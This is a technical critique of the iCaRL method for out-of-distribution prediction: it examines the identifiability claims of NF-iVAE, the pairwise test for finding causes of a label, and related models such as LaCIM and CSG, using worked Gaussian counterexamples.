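Independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = z₁ + z₂ + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance s². Before we know y, knowing z₁ doesn't help us predict z₂. But once we know that y = 3, learning that z₁ = 3 suggests that z₂ is near 0, and learning that z₁ = 0 suggests that z₂ is near 3.

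The density of the two latents given y is proportional to p(z₁)·p(z₂)·p(y | z₁, z₂), so its logarithm is

−½(z₁² + z₂²) − (y − z₁ − z₂)²/(2s²) + constant

Multiplying out the second square gives

−½(1 + 1/s²)(z₁² + z₂²) + (y/s²)(z₁ + z₂) − (1/s²)·z₁z₂ + constant

The constant can depend on y but not on the latents. The expression is the log-density of a Gaussian. Ignoring the signs and the ½, its correlation is minus the weight of z₁z₂ divided by the weight of the squares, which equals −1/(1 + s²). The correlation is −0.09 when s² = 10, −0.5 when s² = 1 and −0.91 when s² = 0.1. So the factorized prior is most wrong where the causes nearly determine the label, as with pictures that anyone can label correctly.

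The factorized prior fails even when the causal graph is simple. Lu and colleagues assume that any two causes of y are independent given the environment, and that any other pair of latents is independent given y and the environment. These assumptions rule out hidden common causes and arrows between latents, so the latents can be related only through y and the environment.

Conditioning on the environment alone does not solve the problem either. If the example also includes an effect z₃ = y + more noise, neither u = e nor u = (y, e) makes all three latents independent. Given only e, z₁ and z₂ are independent, but each is correlated with z₃. Given y as well, z₃ is independent of both, but z₁ and z₂ are correlated with each other.

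Combining a factorized prior with iCaRL is also odd because the method's second step recognizes causes as pairs of latents that become more dependent once y is fixed, and the prior rules out that pattern.

### What a factorized model finds instead

If someone fits iVAE to such data anyway, the result can be a perfect fit with the wrong latents. Let the environment set the means of the two causes, a variance v that they share, and the noise variance s². Rotate the latents by 45 degrees, as before, so that z̃₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z̃₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and write m̃₁ and m̃₂ for the rotated means. The log-density given y and e is then

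−(z̃₁ − m̃₁)²/(2v) − (z̃₂ − m̃₂)²/(2v) − (y − √2·z̃₂)²/(2s²) + constant

No term contains both z̃₁ and z̃₂, so the rotated latents are independent given y and e and satisfy the factorized prior that the true latents violate. If the two means, v and s² all vary enough between environments, the natural parameters of z̃₁ and z̃₂ also change in all four directions that the iVAE theorem requires. With unlimited data, iVAE then recovers the sum and difference of the causes instead of the causes themselves, and nothing in the fit reveals the mistake. Prediction does not suffer, because y depends only on the sum.

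The 45-degree rotation no longer works if the two causes have different variances, but with only two training environments some other linear mixture always does. In this example the covariance of the latents given y and e doesn't depend on y, so there is one covariance matrix per environment, and for any two covariance matrices there is an invertible linear map that makes both diagonal. With three or more environments there is usually no such map, and the factorized model can't fit them all exactly. If x has no noise, keeping the true latents and treating them as independent lowers the average log-likelihood by −½·log(1 − ρ²) per data point, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = −0.5 that is 0.14. Training will therefore tend to favor distorted latents over the true ones whenever the distortion makes them less dependent.

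### Moving the dependence into the base measure

Lu and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of their paper for pointing out an issue with their use of the iVAE result, but they don't say what the issue was. Their closing discussion still says that, under their assumptions, the representation factorizes given the outcome and the environment, which contradicts the later version's prior. The sentence is probably left over from a version that applied the iVAE theorem unchanged. The later version keeps full conditional independence only as an optional shortcut for targets with a single cause, where there is no second cause that could become dependent on the first given y.

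ICE-BeeM, a model that Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues published in 2020, already offered one way to loosen the prior. It keeps an exponential family but, as Lu and colleagues describe it, lets the base measure Q be any function of all the latents together, whereas Q in iVAE is a product with one factor per latent. Q can therefore represent dependence between the latents. The exponential part, which contains everything that changes with u, must still be a sum of terms that each involve one latent.

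In the example, the only term that contains both causes is −(1/s²)·z₁z₂. If s² is the same in every environment, so is the weight of this term, and the factor exp(−z₁z₂/s²) can go into Q. The rest of the exponent is a sum of terms in z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂², each with its own weight, as in iVAE.

The identifiability proof then needs almost no change. Subtracting the log-densities at two values of u removes Q whether or not it factorizes, and the rest of the proof uses only the statistics. The weights still have to vary enough. Changing y alone is not enough, because it shifts the weights of z₁ and z₂ by the same amount, y/s², so the environments also have to change the means and variances of the causes.

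Classification can fit this form too. Let y be 0 or 1, and let h(z) be the log-odds of y = 1 given its causes. Then

log p(y | z) = y·h(z) − log(1 + exp(h(z)))

The last term depends jointly on the causes but not on y. If h is the same in every environment, this term belongs in Q. If h is also a sum of one function per cause, as in logistic regression, then y·h(z) splits into one term per cause, and the exponential part factorizes as ICE-BeeM requires.

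Two ordinary changes to the example break this. One is letting the noise level differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' training environments have noise variances of 10 and 20. With two causes, these variances would give z₁z₂ a weight of −0.1 in one environment and −0.05 in the other, so the term could no longer be part of Q. iCaRL is meant to handle this case, where invariant causal prediction fails.

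The other is an interaction between the causes. If h contains a product such as z₁z₂, because a label applies only when two features occur together, then y·h(z) contains y·z₁z₂. The weight of the product then changes with the label, even if the labeling is the same in every environment.

### Statistics from a neural network

Lu and colleagues go further than ICE-BeeM and let the changing part of the prior contain joint terms. The resulting model is NF-iVAE, whose name stands for a non-factorized iVAE. Its prior is

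p(z | y, e) = Q(z)/Z(y, e) · exp[ T(z)·λ(y, e) ]

The list of statistics T(z) has two parts. T_f(z) contains at least two statistics for each latent on its own, such as z₁ and z₁², as in iVAE. T_NN(z) is the output of a neural network that takes all the latents as input. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, a) from an input a. The weights λ of both parts depend on the label and the environment. The normalizing constant Z no longer has a formula, so Lu and colleagues fit the prior by score matching, which uses slopes of log-densities and doesn't need Z.

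They argue that T_NN allows the prior to capture arbitrary dependencies between the latents, because a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function. They also prove that the latents remain identifiable up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each, a result they call surprising. Their Theorem 1 requires an injective f with second-order cross derivatives, twice differentiable statistics in T_f, enough label-environment pairs for the matrix L to be invertible, and the same conditions on the noise as iVAE. L now has a row for every statistic, so each output of the network adds one to the number of pairs needed.

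The first half of the proof follows iVAE and ends with the same relation, T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, where A is invertible and T now includes the network outputs. The proof that A is invertible relies on the statistics being *strongly exponential*, which amounts to assuming that they are linearly independent, although Lu and colleagues list dropping that assumption as an improvement. Formally, *strongly exponential* means that no weighted sum of the statistics is constant on any region of positive volume. The single ReLU output max(0, z₁ + z₂) violates this because it is zero on half of the plane. The violation matters little, because the step only needs the weaker condition that no weighted sum is constant over the whole latent space.

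The second half of the proof has to show that each recovered latent depends on just one true latent. The function Ψ maps the true latents to the recovered ones, so z̃ = Ψ(z). The proof differentiates the relation with respect to two different true latents, z_s and z_t. Every statistic in T_f involves a single latent, so its cross derivative is zero. For the network part, Lu and colleagues write only that the cross derivatives vanish "by construction".

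The cross derivatives of T_NN vanish because T_NN is a ReLU network, which divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each one. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the cross derivatives of T_NN are zero everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, which have zero volume. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, they would not vanish in general, and the proof would fail at this step.

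The rest of the argument follows the one for iVAE. Since A is invertible, the statistics of the recovered latents also have zero cross derivatives, so (∂z̃₁/∂z_s)·(∂z̃₁/∂z_t) = 0. At each point, z̃₁ can therefore vary with at most one true latent. By continuity, this also holds at the creases, and because Ψ is smooth and invertible, z̃₁ must vary with the same latent in every region.

(A later step, which fixes the form of each latent's own transformation, has a gap. It needs every combination of network outputs to involve more than one latent. But if the outputs are |z₁ + z₂| and |z₁ + z₂| + |z₁|, their difference is |z₁|. By that point each latent already has a coordinate to itself, so the gap affects only how much we know about the transformation.)

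The theorem's main conclusion seems right for the family it describes, but that family is narrower than the phrase "arbitrary dependencies" suggests.

### The Gaussian with a full covariance matrix

The example with changing noise needs the statistic z₁z₂, whose cross derivative is 1 everywhere. No ReLU network computes z₁z₂ exactly. If we add it to T_f directly, the statistics become z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂² and z₁z₂, which together define the family of Gaussians on the plane with any mean and covariance matrix.

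In that family, the latents cannot be identified up to a permutation. Let M be any invertible matrix and let z̃ = Mz. If z has mean μ and covariance Σ for some u, then z̃ is Gaussian with mean Mμ and covariance MΣMᵀ, so its distribution is also in the family. As with the rotations earlier, the mixing function can undo M, so both models give x the same distribution for every u, even though M can mix the latents in any invertible linear way. The argument holds for any number of environments, however much they differ.

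If L is invertible, variation between environments still ensures that the recovered latents are linear mixtures of the true ones. Both z̃₁ and z̃₁² are then weighted sums of the five statistics and a constant, so both are polynomials of degree at most two in the true latents. Squaring a polynomial doubles its degree, so z̃₁ must have degree one. This guarantee is much weaker than iCaRL needs, because a linear mixture can combine a cause of y with an effect of y.

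The same reasoning applies to any prior family. If applying some invertible map to the latents always gives another member of the family, no data can rule that map out. Factorized Gaussians with changing means and variances allow only reordering, shifts and rescaling. Gaussians with full covariance allow every invertible linear map. A family that contained every joint distribution would allow every invertible map, as if we had no side information. A prior that captured arbitrary dependence could therefore never guarantee recovery up to a permutation.

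NF-iVAE avoids the contradiction because a network of fixed size doesn't capture everything. But it can come very close, and then the guarantee means little in practice. Write

z₁z₂ = ¼·[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]

and replace each square by straight segments of width 0.5. As long as both latents lie between −3 and 3, the error in z₁z₂ is at most 0.016. Fewer than 50 ReLUs and a single network output are enough for this. With s² = 1, the density changes by about 3% at most in that region, which holds nearly all of the probability when y is not extreme.

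If we rotate the latents by, say, 30 degrees, they are still Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, so another small ReLU network approximates their prior just as well. We then have two NF-iVAE models whose latents differ by a rotation, and both fit the data almost perfectly. Theorem 1 applies to each of them, so no other model in the family fits *exactly* as well, apart from those that reorder its latents or transform each one separately. But the theorem does not limit how close another model's fit can be. The data could distinguish the two models only through the pattern of creases in their densities, and the true density in this example has no creases.

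Widening the network narrows the gap between the two models further. It doesn't raise the number of label-environment pairs that the theorem requires, because that number depends on how many outputs the network has, not how many units. So the freedom to use a large network, which Lu and colleagues rely on to capture any dependence, also makes wrong latents hard to detect.

The following table applies each prior to the example with two causes, assuming that the means and variances of the causes vary enough.

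| Prior given y and e | Where dependence can enter | s² the same everywhere | s² changes with e | Latents recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE | Nowhere | Not in the family | Not in the family | Order and separate transformations |
| ICE-BeeM | Q, the same for every u | In the family | Not in the family | Order and separate transformations |
| NF-iVAE | Q, and piecewise linear statistics | In the family | Approximated only | Order and separate transformations |
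| Gaussian with any covariance | The weight of z₁z₂ | In the family | In the family | A linear mixture |

Theorem 1 therefore adds to ICE-BeeM only dependence whose strength changes with u and whose form is exactly piecewise linear. Laplace noise in y produces this form of dependence, because log p(y | z) then contains the term −|y − z₁ − z₂|/b, where b is the scale of the noise. For any fixed y, this term is a piecewise linear function of the latents. If y takes only a few values, one network output per value is enough, and b may change between environments. The theorem does not cover Gaussian noise, which is the more common assumption.

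Evidence that NF-iVAE works on dependent latents has to come from experiments, and few experiments test this. Lu and colleagues report that it recovered two dependent latents in a simulation where iVAE and ICE-BeeM failed. Their regression experiments have only one cause and leave the network out of the prior. Alexandru's partial replication, in *Non-factorised identifiable variational autoencoders for causal discovery and out-of-distribution generalisation*, uses the same one-cause model, and its synthetic data contain no second cause that y could make dependent on the first. The paper also restates the identifiability result without examining the proof.

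### How restrictive the exponential family is

Khemakhem and colleagues defend exponential families as able to approximate any density, but this defense has a problem beyond the fixed number of statistics. The iVAE prior is restrictive because it is a product of one distribution per latent, not because those distributions belong to an exponential family. A richer family makes each latent's own distribution more flexible but can't make the latents depend on each other, so no number of statistics per latent can produce the correlation of −0.5 in the example.

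The approximation claim is true for a joint prior, but it is no longer reassuring. A family that can approximate every density is useful for modeling the distribution of x, but the same flexibility admits rival models with other latents, which is a problem when the goal is to recover z. Identifiability comes from what the family excludes, so an assumption that excludes almost nothing can contribute little to it.

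Lu and colleagues assume a data-generating process in which a cause may depend on the environment alone, with a prior p(z₁ | e), while NF-iVAE uses a joint prior given both y and e. They argue that this mismatch doesn't matter in practice because the posterior distribution of the latents given x, y and e is the same in both models. That is correct when f and the priors are known. But when they have to be learned, the general prior allows many models that the causal assumptions would exclude.

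In the example, suppose all the latents are causes of y, so they are independent given the environment e. If we drop the label and let u be the environment alone, the factorized prior is correct, whatever happens to s². If the causes' variances change relative to each other, a linear mixture of the causes won't generally stay independent in every environment. The ordinary iVAE theorem therefore separates the causes, though the environments must now provide all the variation that the label used to help provide. Theorem 1 doesn't use the independence of the causes given e. A prior that did could rule out the mixtures that a full-covariance Gaussian given y and e allows.

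Choosing a prior is harder when some latents are effects of the label y. These effects are independent of the causes only given y, so their prior needs a u that includes y, while the prior on the causes needs a u that excludes it. Giving each latent the right prior would require knowing in advance which latents are causes, but iCaRL identifies the causes only after recovering the latents.

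## Choosing the causes of the target and predicting in a new environment

Suppose the first step of iCaRL worked, so each latent has its own coordinate. The remaining steps choose the causes of y and use them to predict y. These steps need assumptions about causes, most of which Lu and colleagues group as Assumption 1.

### Assumption 1, part by part

Under part (a), every latent depends on y, on the environment e, or on both. Lu and colleagues argue that a latent unrelated to either is useless for predicting y, so learning should discard it as noise. But the angle of the light in a photograph may vary in the same way for every animal and country and still change all the pixels. It enters x through f, so it doesn't fit the additive noise term ε. Its natural parameters are also constant, so the identifiability theorem can't guarantee its recovery as a latent.

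Under part (b), the causal graph of the latents and y has no loops. Apart from that, Lu and colleagues allow any arrows between latents. A latent that is not a cause of y may be an effect of y, or may be correlated with y because they share a cause. This is much looser than the pattern of independences described earlier, which Assumption 1 does not include.

By part (c), x doesn't depend on y or e once the latents are known. So f and the noise in x are the same in every environment, and x depends on the label only through the latents.

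Under part (d), y doesn't depend on e once its direct causes are known. Lu and colleagues say this can be relaxed to require only that the mean of y given its causes stay the same, which lets the noise in y vary between environments. The relaxation doesn't help with a binary label, because its mean determines its whole distribution. If annotators mislabel 25% of the animals in one country and 10% in another, the probability of the label "cow" given a cow's shape changes from 0.75 to 0.9, and part (d) fails in both forms.

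A footnote adds that no unobserved variable influences two or more of z, y, x and e.

### Finding pairs of causes

Lu and colleagues look for the direct causes of y using the dependence that arises between two causes once y is fixed. They test pairs of latents for independence, first without conditioning on y and then given y. They take the direct causes to be a set of latents in which every pair becomes more dependent given y.

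The rule works when the latents are related only through y. A cause and an effect of y are dependent but become independent given y, as do two effects of y.

The unknown transformation of each latent does not affect this step. If z̃₁ = g₁(z₁) and g₁ is invertible, then knowing z̃₁ is the same as knowing z₁, so the transformed latents are independent given y exactly when the original ones are. Correlations change under such transformations, but the kernel tests that Lu and colleagues use can detect dependence of any form. The tests can fail if the recovered latents are still mixtures of the true ones. When Lu and colleagues replaced NF-iVAE with an ordinary VAE, the tests usually marked either all of the latents as causes or none.

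Lu and colleagues judge whether dependence has increased by comparing the p-values of the two tests, but a p-value is a poor measure of how strong a dependence is. If a pair is independent both before and after y is fixed, each p-value is a random number between 0 and 1, so the second is smaller about half of the time, and a threshold is needed as well. With 50 latents, the number they use for photographs, there are 1,225 pairs to test. In very large samples, even a slight dependence makes both p-values practically zero, so they are hard to compare. Alexandru also found the kernel test very slow on large inputs, because its running time grows with the cube of the sample size.

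### An effect that passes the test

Lu and colleagues say that dependence increases *only* when both latents are causes. This is false if latents can influence each other. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let

y = z₁ + z₂ + noise,  z₄ = 0.1y + z₂ + noise

with both noise variances equal to one. Here z₄ is an effect of y and of z₂. The variance of y is 3, so fixing y gives z₁ and z₂ a covariance of −1/3 and reduces the variance of each to 2/3. Since z₄ contains z₂, it inherits the negative covariance with z₁.

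| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given y | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ (both causes) | 0 | −0.50 | Increases |
| z₁ and z₄ (cause and effect) | 0.07 | −0.32 | Increases |
| z₂ and z₄ (cause and effect) | 0.74 | 0.63 | Decreases |

The effect z₄ passes the test with z₁, and it can pass even without the arrow from y to z₄. If z₄ = z₂ + noise, its correlation with z₁ goes from exactly 0 to −0.32. In that case z₄ is correlated with y only because z₂ influences both, and Lu and colleagues explicitly allow latents of this kind.

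Their rule requires every pair in the set to pass. This excludes the set of all three, because z₂ and z₄ fail, but {z₁, z₂} and {z₁, z₄} both satisfy it. Choosing the pair with the larger increase gives the right answer here, but not in general. If z₄ = y − z₁ + z₂ + noise, the correlation between z₁ and z₄ goes from 0 to −0.71, a larger increase than for the true causes.

The appendices don't exclude these cases. The shortcut for targets with a single cause would rule out z₄, but it doesn't apply when there are two. Lu and colleagues also suggest a fallback for weak signals, which accepts a latent if it is dependent, given y, on more than half of the other causes. Since z₄ is dependent on both z₁ and z₂ given y, the fallback would let it in. (The fallback also accepts a latent whose average p-value is *above* a threshold. This looks like a slip, since a high p-value means that the test found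 no dependence.)

The rule can also miss true causes. Suppose z₁ influences z₂ with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and each still has variance one. With y = z₁ + z₂ + noise as before, the correlation between z₁ and z₂ given y is −0.14. Conditioning on y weakens their dependence, so the rule rejects both true causes.

Another error arises if the tests ignore the environment. Let e be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z₂ = e + noise and z₄ = e + noise, with z₁ and y as before. z₄ now depends only on the environment and noise. It is independent of z₁, but their correlation after a linear adjustment for y is −0.22, because y carries information about z₂, and so about e. Conditioning on e in both tests removes this error. Lu and colleagues state the rule with conditioning on y alone, although elsewhere they mention conditioning on both y and e.

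A wrongly chosen effect can do more harm if it replaces a cause than if it is added to the full set of causes. In the first example, the best predictor from z₁ and z₂ has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. The best predictor from z₁ and z₄ puts a weight of 0.54 on z₄ and has an error of 1.35 in training. If the noise variance of z₄ rises from 1 to 100 in a new environment, this predictor's error rises to about 30. A predictor that uses all three latents puts a weight of only 0.1 on z₄, and the same change raises its error from 0.99 to 1.96. For both predictors that use z₄, the worst-case error is infinite if an intervention can set z₄ to any value.

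Comparing the training environments could reveal some of these mistakes. If the noise variance of z₄ is 1 in one training environment and 4 in another, the best weight on z₄ in the wrong pair is 0.54 in the first and 0.23 in the second, while the weights for the true causes stay at 1. Checking which candidate set has stable weights would identify the right one. iCaRL doesn't include such a check when there are several causes, and the check would help only if the training environments changed z₄.

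### A single cause

If no pair passes, Lu and colleagues conclude that y has at most one cause among the latents, which they consider highly unlikely in real applications. They then use an existing algorithm to build the causal graph in the neighborhood of y and identify the parent from it. The shortcut, which requires all latents to be independent given y and e, examines each latent zᵢ separately. Up to ten graphs can connect zᵢ, y and e, and independence tests sort them as follows.

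| What the tests find | What zᵢ is |
|---|---|
| y depends on zᵢ and on e; zᵢ and e are independent | Cause of y |
| All three are dependent; y and e are independent given zᵢ | Cause of y |
| zᵢ depends on y and on e; y and e are independent | Effect of y |
| All three are dependent; zᵢ and e are independent given y | Effect of y |
| All three are dependent; zᵢ and y are independent given e | Neither |
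| zᵢ depends on e; y is independent of both | Neither |
| zᵢ and y are dependent; e is independent of both | Cause or effect |
| All three are dependent, whatever is fixed | Cause or effect |

Independence tests alone are not enough for the last two rows. When e is unrelated to both variables, Lu and colleagues use methods that infer the direction from the shape of the relationship. One method fits y as a function of zᵢ plus noise, then zᵢ as a function of y plus noise, and selects the direction in which the noise is independent of the input. If the relationship is linear and the variables are Gaussian, both directions fit equally well. Distortion of the recovered latents can also matter, because an effect of the form h(y) + noise generally loses that form under a nonlinear transformation. With Gaussian statistics, each latent is only shifted and rescaled, which preserves the form.

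Lu and colleagues' simulated data for a single cause fall in this row. Only the noise in z₂ changes between environments, and the noise in y is zero, so y equals z₁ exactly and no analysis of the data can determine whether z₁ causes y or y causes z₁.

In the last row, Lu and colleagues borrow a heuristic that assumes the distribution of a cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause change independently of each other across environments. The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues doesn't fit this assumption well, because v₁ and v₂ rise together from one training environment to the other.

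Alexandru had trouble finding the direction of causation in practice. For the model with y = z₁, he recovered the latents well, with a mean correlation coefficient (the average correlation between true and recovered latents after matching) above 0.9. He then applied the PC algorithm, which builds a causal graph from independence tests, to y and the recovered latents. The graphs differed between identically trained networks. Some arrows pointed the wrong way or both ways, and in one graph every variable caused every other. Part of this was expected, because z₁ → y → z₂ and z₁ ← y → z₂ imply the same independences, so the tests can't distinguish them. He concluded that iCaRL doesn't generalize if one can't recover the parents of y.

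Sometimes the target has no causes among the latents. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, y comes first and all the latents are its effects, including the stable ones. An accurate and stable predictor exists there, but a method that keeps only causes would correctly find none and discard every latent. Researchers disagree about whether image labels are like this. On one view, the digit a writer has in mind causes the strokes on the page, so the label comes before the image. Arjovsky and colleagues held that people look at an image and then produce the label. Lu and colleagues propose that hidden variables cause both the image and the label, which is the case iCaRL needs.

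### Predicting without the label

The third step begins by pooling the environments and training a predictor w of y from the chosen causes. This training needs no penalty such as IRM's, because the same w is optimal in every environment by part (d).

In training, Lu and colleagues compute the latents with the encoder, which takes x, y and e as input. In a new environment y is unknown and e is a value that the encoder has never had. So they search for latents that reproduce x through the learned decoder, which is their estimate of f. Writing z_p for the causes and z_c for the other latents, they print the problem as

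maximize log p(x | z_p, z_c) + λ₁‖z_p‖² + λ₂‖z_c‖² over z_p and z_c, with λ₁ > 0 and λ₂ > 0

The plus signs in front of the penalties must be a mistake, because the penalties are meant to keep the latents at a reasonable scale, but as printed they reward large values. For digit images, the decoder's output passes through a sigmoid and stays between 0 and 1, so the likelihood term can't fall below a certain value however large the latents become. The printed objective then has no maximum, because moving the latents farther from zero can always increase it. With minus signs, the penalties act like a Gaussian prior centered on zero. This helps when x is noisy, but it pulls the estimated causes toward zero even in an environment where their true values are far from it.

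The search starts from latent values of training examples and runs for several steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. It fits all the latents jointly, including the spurious ones, because every pixel may depend on all of them. After the search, the method drops z_c and applies w to z_p.

The encoder takes y as input in training, so information about y can leak into the latents from which w learns to predict y. Suppose that z₁ has variance one, y = z₁ + noise and x = z₁ + noise, where the two noises are independent and have variance one. The ideal encoder returns (x + y)/3, and the best predictor of y from this is 1.5 times its value. In a new environment, the search without penalties returns x, so the prediction is 1.5x. Its mean squared error is 3.5, compared with 2 for always predicting 0. Lu and colleagues argue that noise matters little when x has many more coordinates than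 z, and the example supports this. If x has 100 coordinates, each equal to z₁ plus independent noise, the factor drops from 1.5 to 1.01 and the leak almost disappears. It remains a problem for any cause that is hard to infer from x.

### Proposition 1 and the theorem behind it

Proposition 1 of Lu and colleagues states that, under Assumption 1 and the conditions of their identifiability and consistency theorems, iCaRL's predictor generalizes optimally out of distribution in the limit of infinite data. "Optimally" means that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error over all environments. The proof takes this from Theorem A.1 of Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021).

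The theorem makes precise the link between stability and causation that Arjovsky and colleagues stated. It assumes a causal model in which we observe all variables other than y, and it covers all environments produced by interventions on any equations except the one for y. The invariant predictors are exactly those that equal the mean of y given its direct causes. They are also exactly those that have the smallest worst-case error and whose classifier w is optimal on its features in every environment.

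The argument uses environments in which an intervention fixes every variable except y at some value. The best prediction there is the mean of y given those values, which depends only on the direct causes of y. An invariant predictor has to be optimal in each of these environments, so it must equal this mean everywhere.

No predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the one that equals this mean. Its error in any environment is an average of its errors at individual points, so it can't exceed its error at the worst point. Some environment fixes the variables at that point, and no predictor does better there. Arjovsky assumes a compact set of possible values to guarantee that a worst point exists. Gaussian latents violate this assumption, but a point where the error is close to the worst would also work.

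Lu and colleagues also read the theorem as showing that *any* predictor with optimal generalization uses only the causes. This is true if optimality includes the condition on w, but not if it means only the smallest worst-case error. Suppose the noise in y has variance 4 where z₁ = 2 and variance 1 where z₁ = 0. A predictor that is off by 1 at z₁ = 0 has a mean squared error of 2 there, so its worst-case error can still be 4. Proposition 1 requires only that the mean given the causes is optimal, which is true.

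The theorem also implies that, once the causes are known, w can be learned from any single environment in which the features take all possible values. iCaRL therefore needs several environments only to recover the latents and sometimes to identify the causes.

### From the theorem to actual predictions

Proposition 1 has a gap because it treats the causes as observed, while iCaRL has to infer them. Lu and colleagues fill this gap by relying on the recovery of the latents from x, y and e, but in a new environment only x is available. This doesn't matter if x has no noise and the decoder is exact, because f is injective and the latents are a function of x.

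When the observations are noisy, even a perfect decoder doesn't give a predictor that is optimal in every environment. Let y = z₁ + noise and x = z₁ + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and the noise in x has variance one. The best predictor of y from x is x multiplied by v₁/(v₁ + 1), where v₁ is the variance of z₁. The factor is 0.5 when v₁ = 1 and 0.8 when v₁ = 4. The relation between z₁ and y is stable, but the prediction has to be made from x, whose relation to y changes with v₁.

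The decoder is also reliable only within the range of the training data. Let x = z₁ + z₁³, and suppose that training covers values of z₁ between −2 and 2. Beyond 2, a ReLU decoder might continue in a straight line with slope 13. In a new environment with z₁ = 4, x is 68, and the search returns 6.5 for z₁. If y = z₁ + noise, this adds about 6 to the squared error, even if w is exactly right. A shift in a spurious latent can cause similar errors. When z_c leaves the range of the training data, the decoder predicts x incorrectly, and the search may adjust z_p to compensate. This is a problem for iCaRL because its main purpose is to handle such shifts.

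Lu and colleagues address coverage by noting that their prior has full support, so it gives positive density to every value of the latents. That is enough in the limit of infinite data. But a standard Gaussian falls more than five standard deviations from its mean only about six times in ten million, so a training set of 60,000 examples will almost certainly contain no such value. Combinations can be missing too. If the training photographs include cows and beaches but no cows on beaches, the decoder has to extrapolate to a cow on a beach, the example that motivated the method.

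A hidden confounder would break the argument even if one could observe z directly. Let c be an unobserved variable with variance 1, and let z₁ = c + noise and y = z₁ + c + noise. The average of y given z₁ is 1.5·z₁ when the noise in z₁ has variance 1, but 1.25·z₁ when that variance is 3. The relation between z₁ and y changes with the variance of the noise in z₁, even though z₁ is a direct cause of y.

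## Separating only the stable block from the rest

iCaRL recovers every latent separately because its search for causes tests latents in pairs. The final predictor needs less. Suppose the latents split into a block a that we want to keep and a block b that we want to drop, and a method recovers ã = H(a), where H is some unknown invertible function. H may mix the members of a in any way, but a flexible predictor trained on ã can undo it. Only a trace of b in ã does harm. Researchers call this weaker goal *block identification*. (Other routes to a block, such as recovering a linear subspace or using interventions on the latents, start from different assumptions.)

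Methods differ in which latents they put in the stable block a. Some include the direct causes of y, even if the distribution of those causes changes between environments. Others sort the latents by whether their distribution changes. These rules conflict in the three-variable model, because the variance of the stable feature z₁ differs between environments.

### Letting the label pick out the causes

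The model LaCIM, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) propose in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, puts the causes of y in a. In their example, people go out to photograph cats and dogs. The time and the weather affect both which animals they meet and whether the ground is grass or snow. Time and weather form a hidden confounder C, and each photographer is an environment with different habits. The label depends only on the animal's features a, and the image depends on a and on the scene b:

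y = g(a) + noise,  x = f(a, b) + noise

The latents are independent given C and the environment, and each has an exponential-family distribution, as in iVAE. But C is hidden, so the distribution of the latents in one environment is a mixture over the values of C. Lu and colleagues say that their causal graph covers this scenario, and it does if arrows between latents stand in for C. NF-iVAE's prior generally doesn't cover it, because changing the mixture's proportions changes terms in the mixture's log-density that involve several latents at once, and these terms aren't piecewise linear.

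Under the conditions of LaCIM's theorem, the components of the mixture can be recovered from the data, so each combination of a value of C and an environment serves as a value of u. If C has R values, m environments supply mR combinations. The theorem requires m ≥ R and mR ≥ K + 1, where K is the number of statistics in whichever block has more. With five Gaussian latents in each block, K is 10, and iVAE would need 21 values of u. LaCIM needs four environments if C has three values but 20 if C has 20 values, and the number of values can't be observed directly because C is hidden. Two of the three real-data tasks of Sun and colleagues have only two training environments, so the theorem allows at most one Gaussian latent per block for them. Sun and colleagues name the number of environments as a possible drawback.

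In return the theorem promises more than a block. It recovers the statistics of each latent up to order and a constant shift, and it never mixes a with b. (The abstract of the published version, *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, repeats the claim that nothing from the other latents gets into the causal factor.)

The label y separates a from b. Deconvolution removes the noise from x and y, as in the iVAE proof, and leaves g(a) as the noise-free part of y, where g is invertible by assumption. A second model that fits the data equally well gives the same noise-free y, so g̃(ã) = g(a), and ã = g̃⁻¹(g(a)) depends on a alone. Sun and colleagues describe a as the information that x and y share. This step uses only one environment. Multiple environments are needed only to separate the components within each block.

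Because g is continuous and invertible, it can't map two dimensions to one, so if y is a single number, a can contain only one latent. The earlier example with two causes, y = z₁ + z₂ + noise, fits the equations above only if we define a as the sum z₁ + z₂ and put the difference in b. As when iVAE recovered the sum and the difference, this is enough for prediction but doesn't recover z₁ and z₂ separately.

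For class labels, Sun and colleagues show that identifiable models can approximate, arbitrarily well, any LaCIM model that meets smoothness conditions. This is weak reassurance, because the approximated model may still not be identifiable. For example, two Gaussian latents whose variances always change in the same ratio are not separately identifiable, but identifiable latents whose variances change in slightly different ratios can approximate them arbitrarily well.

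iCaRL's search for latents in a new environment also comes from LaCIM, and so do the misplaced plus signs in front of its penalties.

### What a single environment can guarantee

If the label alone separates a from b, one environment should be enough. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this kind in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. Their causal semantic generative model (CSG) has the same arrows as LaCIM from a to y and from a and b to x. It drops the confounder, the factorized prior and the exponential family, and allows any joint distribution p(a, b). Only p(a, b) changes between environments. They argue for the arrows with a thought experiment about a photographer who also labels the pictures. Breaking the camera sensor changes the image but not the label, and distracting the photographer changes the label but not the image, so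 neither the image nor the label causes the other.

The theorem requires an invertible f, an injective g, additive noise and a match between the learned and true distributions of x and y. The noise in x must either be vanishingly small or have a Fourier transform that is almost never zero. Under these conditions, the learned version of the stable block a contains nothing of the true b. The learned b may contain some of a, which is harmless.

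The remaining condition is that log p(a, b) and its first and second derivatives are bounded. This excludes data in which every desk stands in a workspace and every bed in a bedroom, where no method could tell whether the label refers to the furniture or the room. Taken literally, it also excludes Gaussian latents, because a density whose logarithm is bounded can only integrate to one over a region of finite volume. The theorem applies equally whether half of the desks stand in workspaces or 999 of every 1,000 do. With unlimited data there are always enough exceptions to tell the furniture from the room, but a real training set might contain only three.

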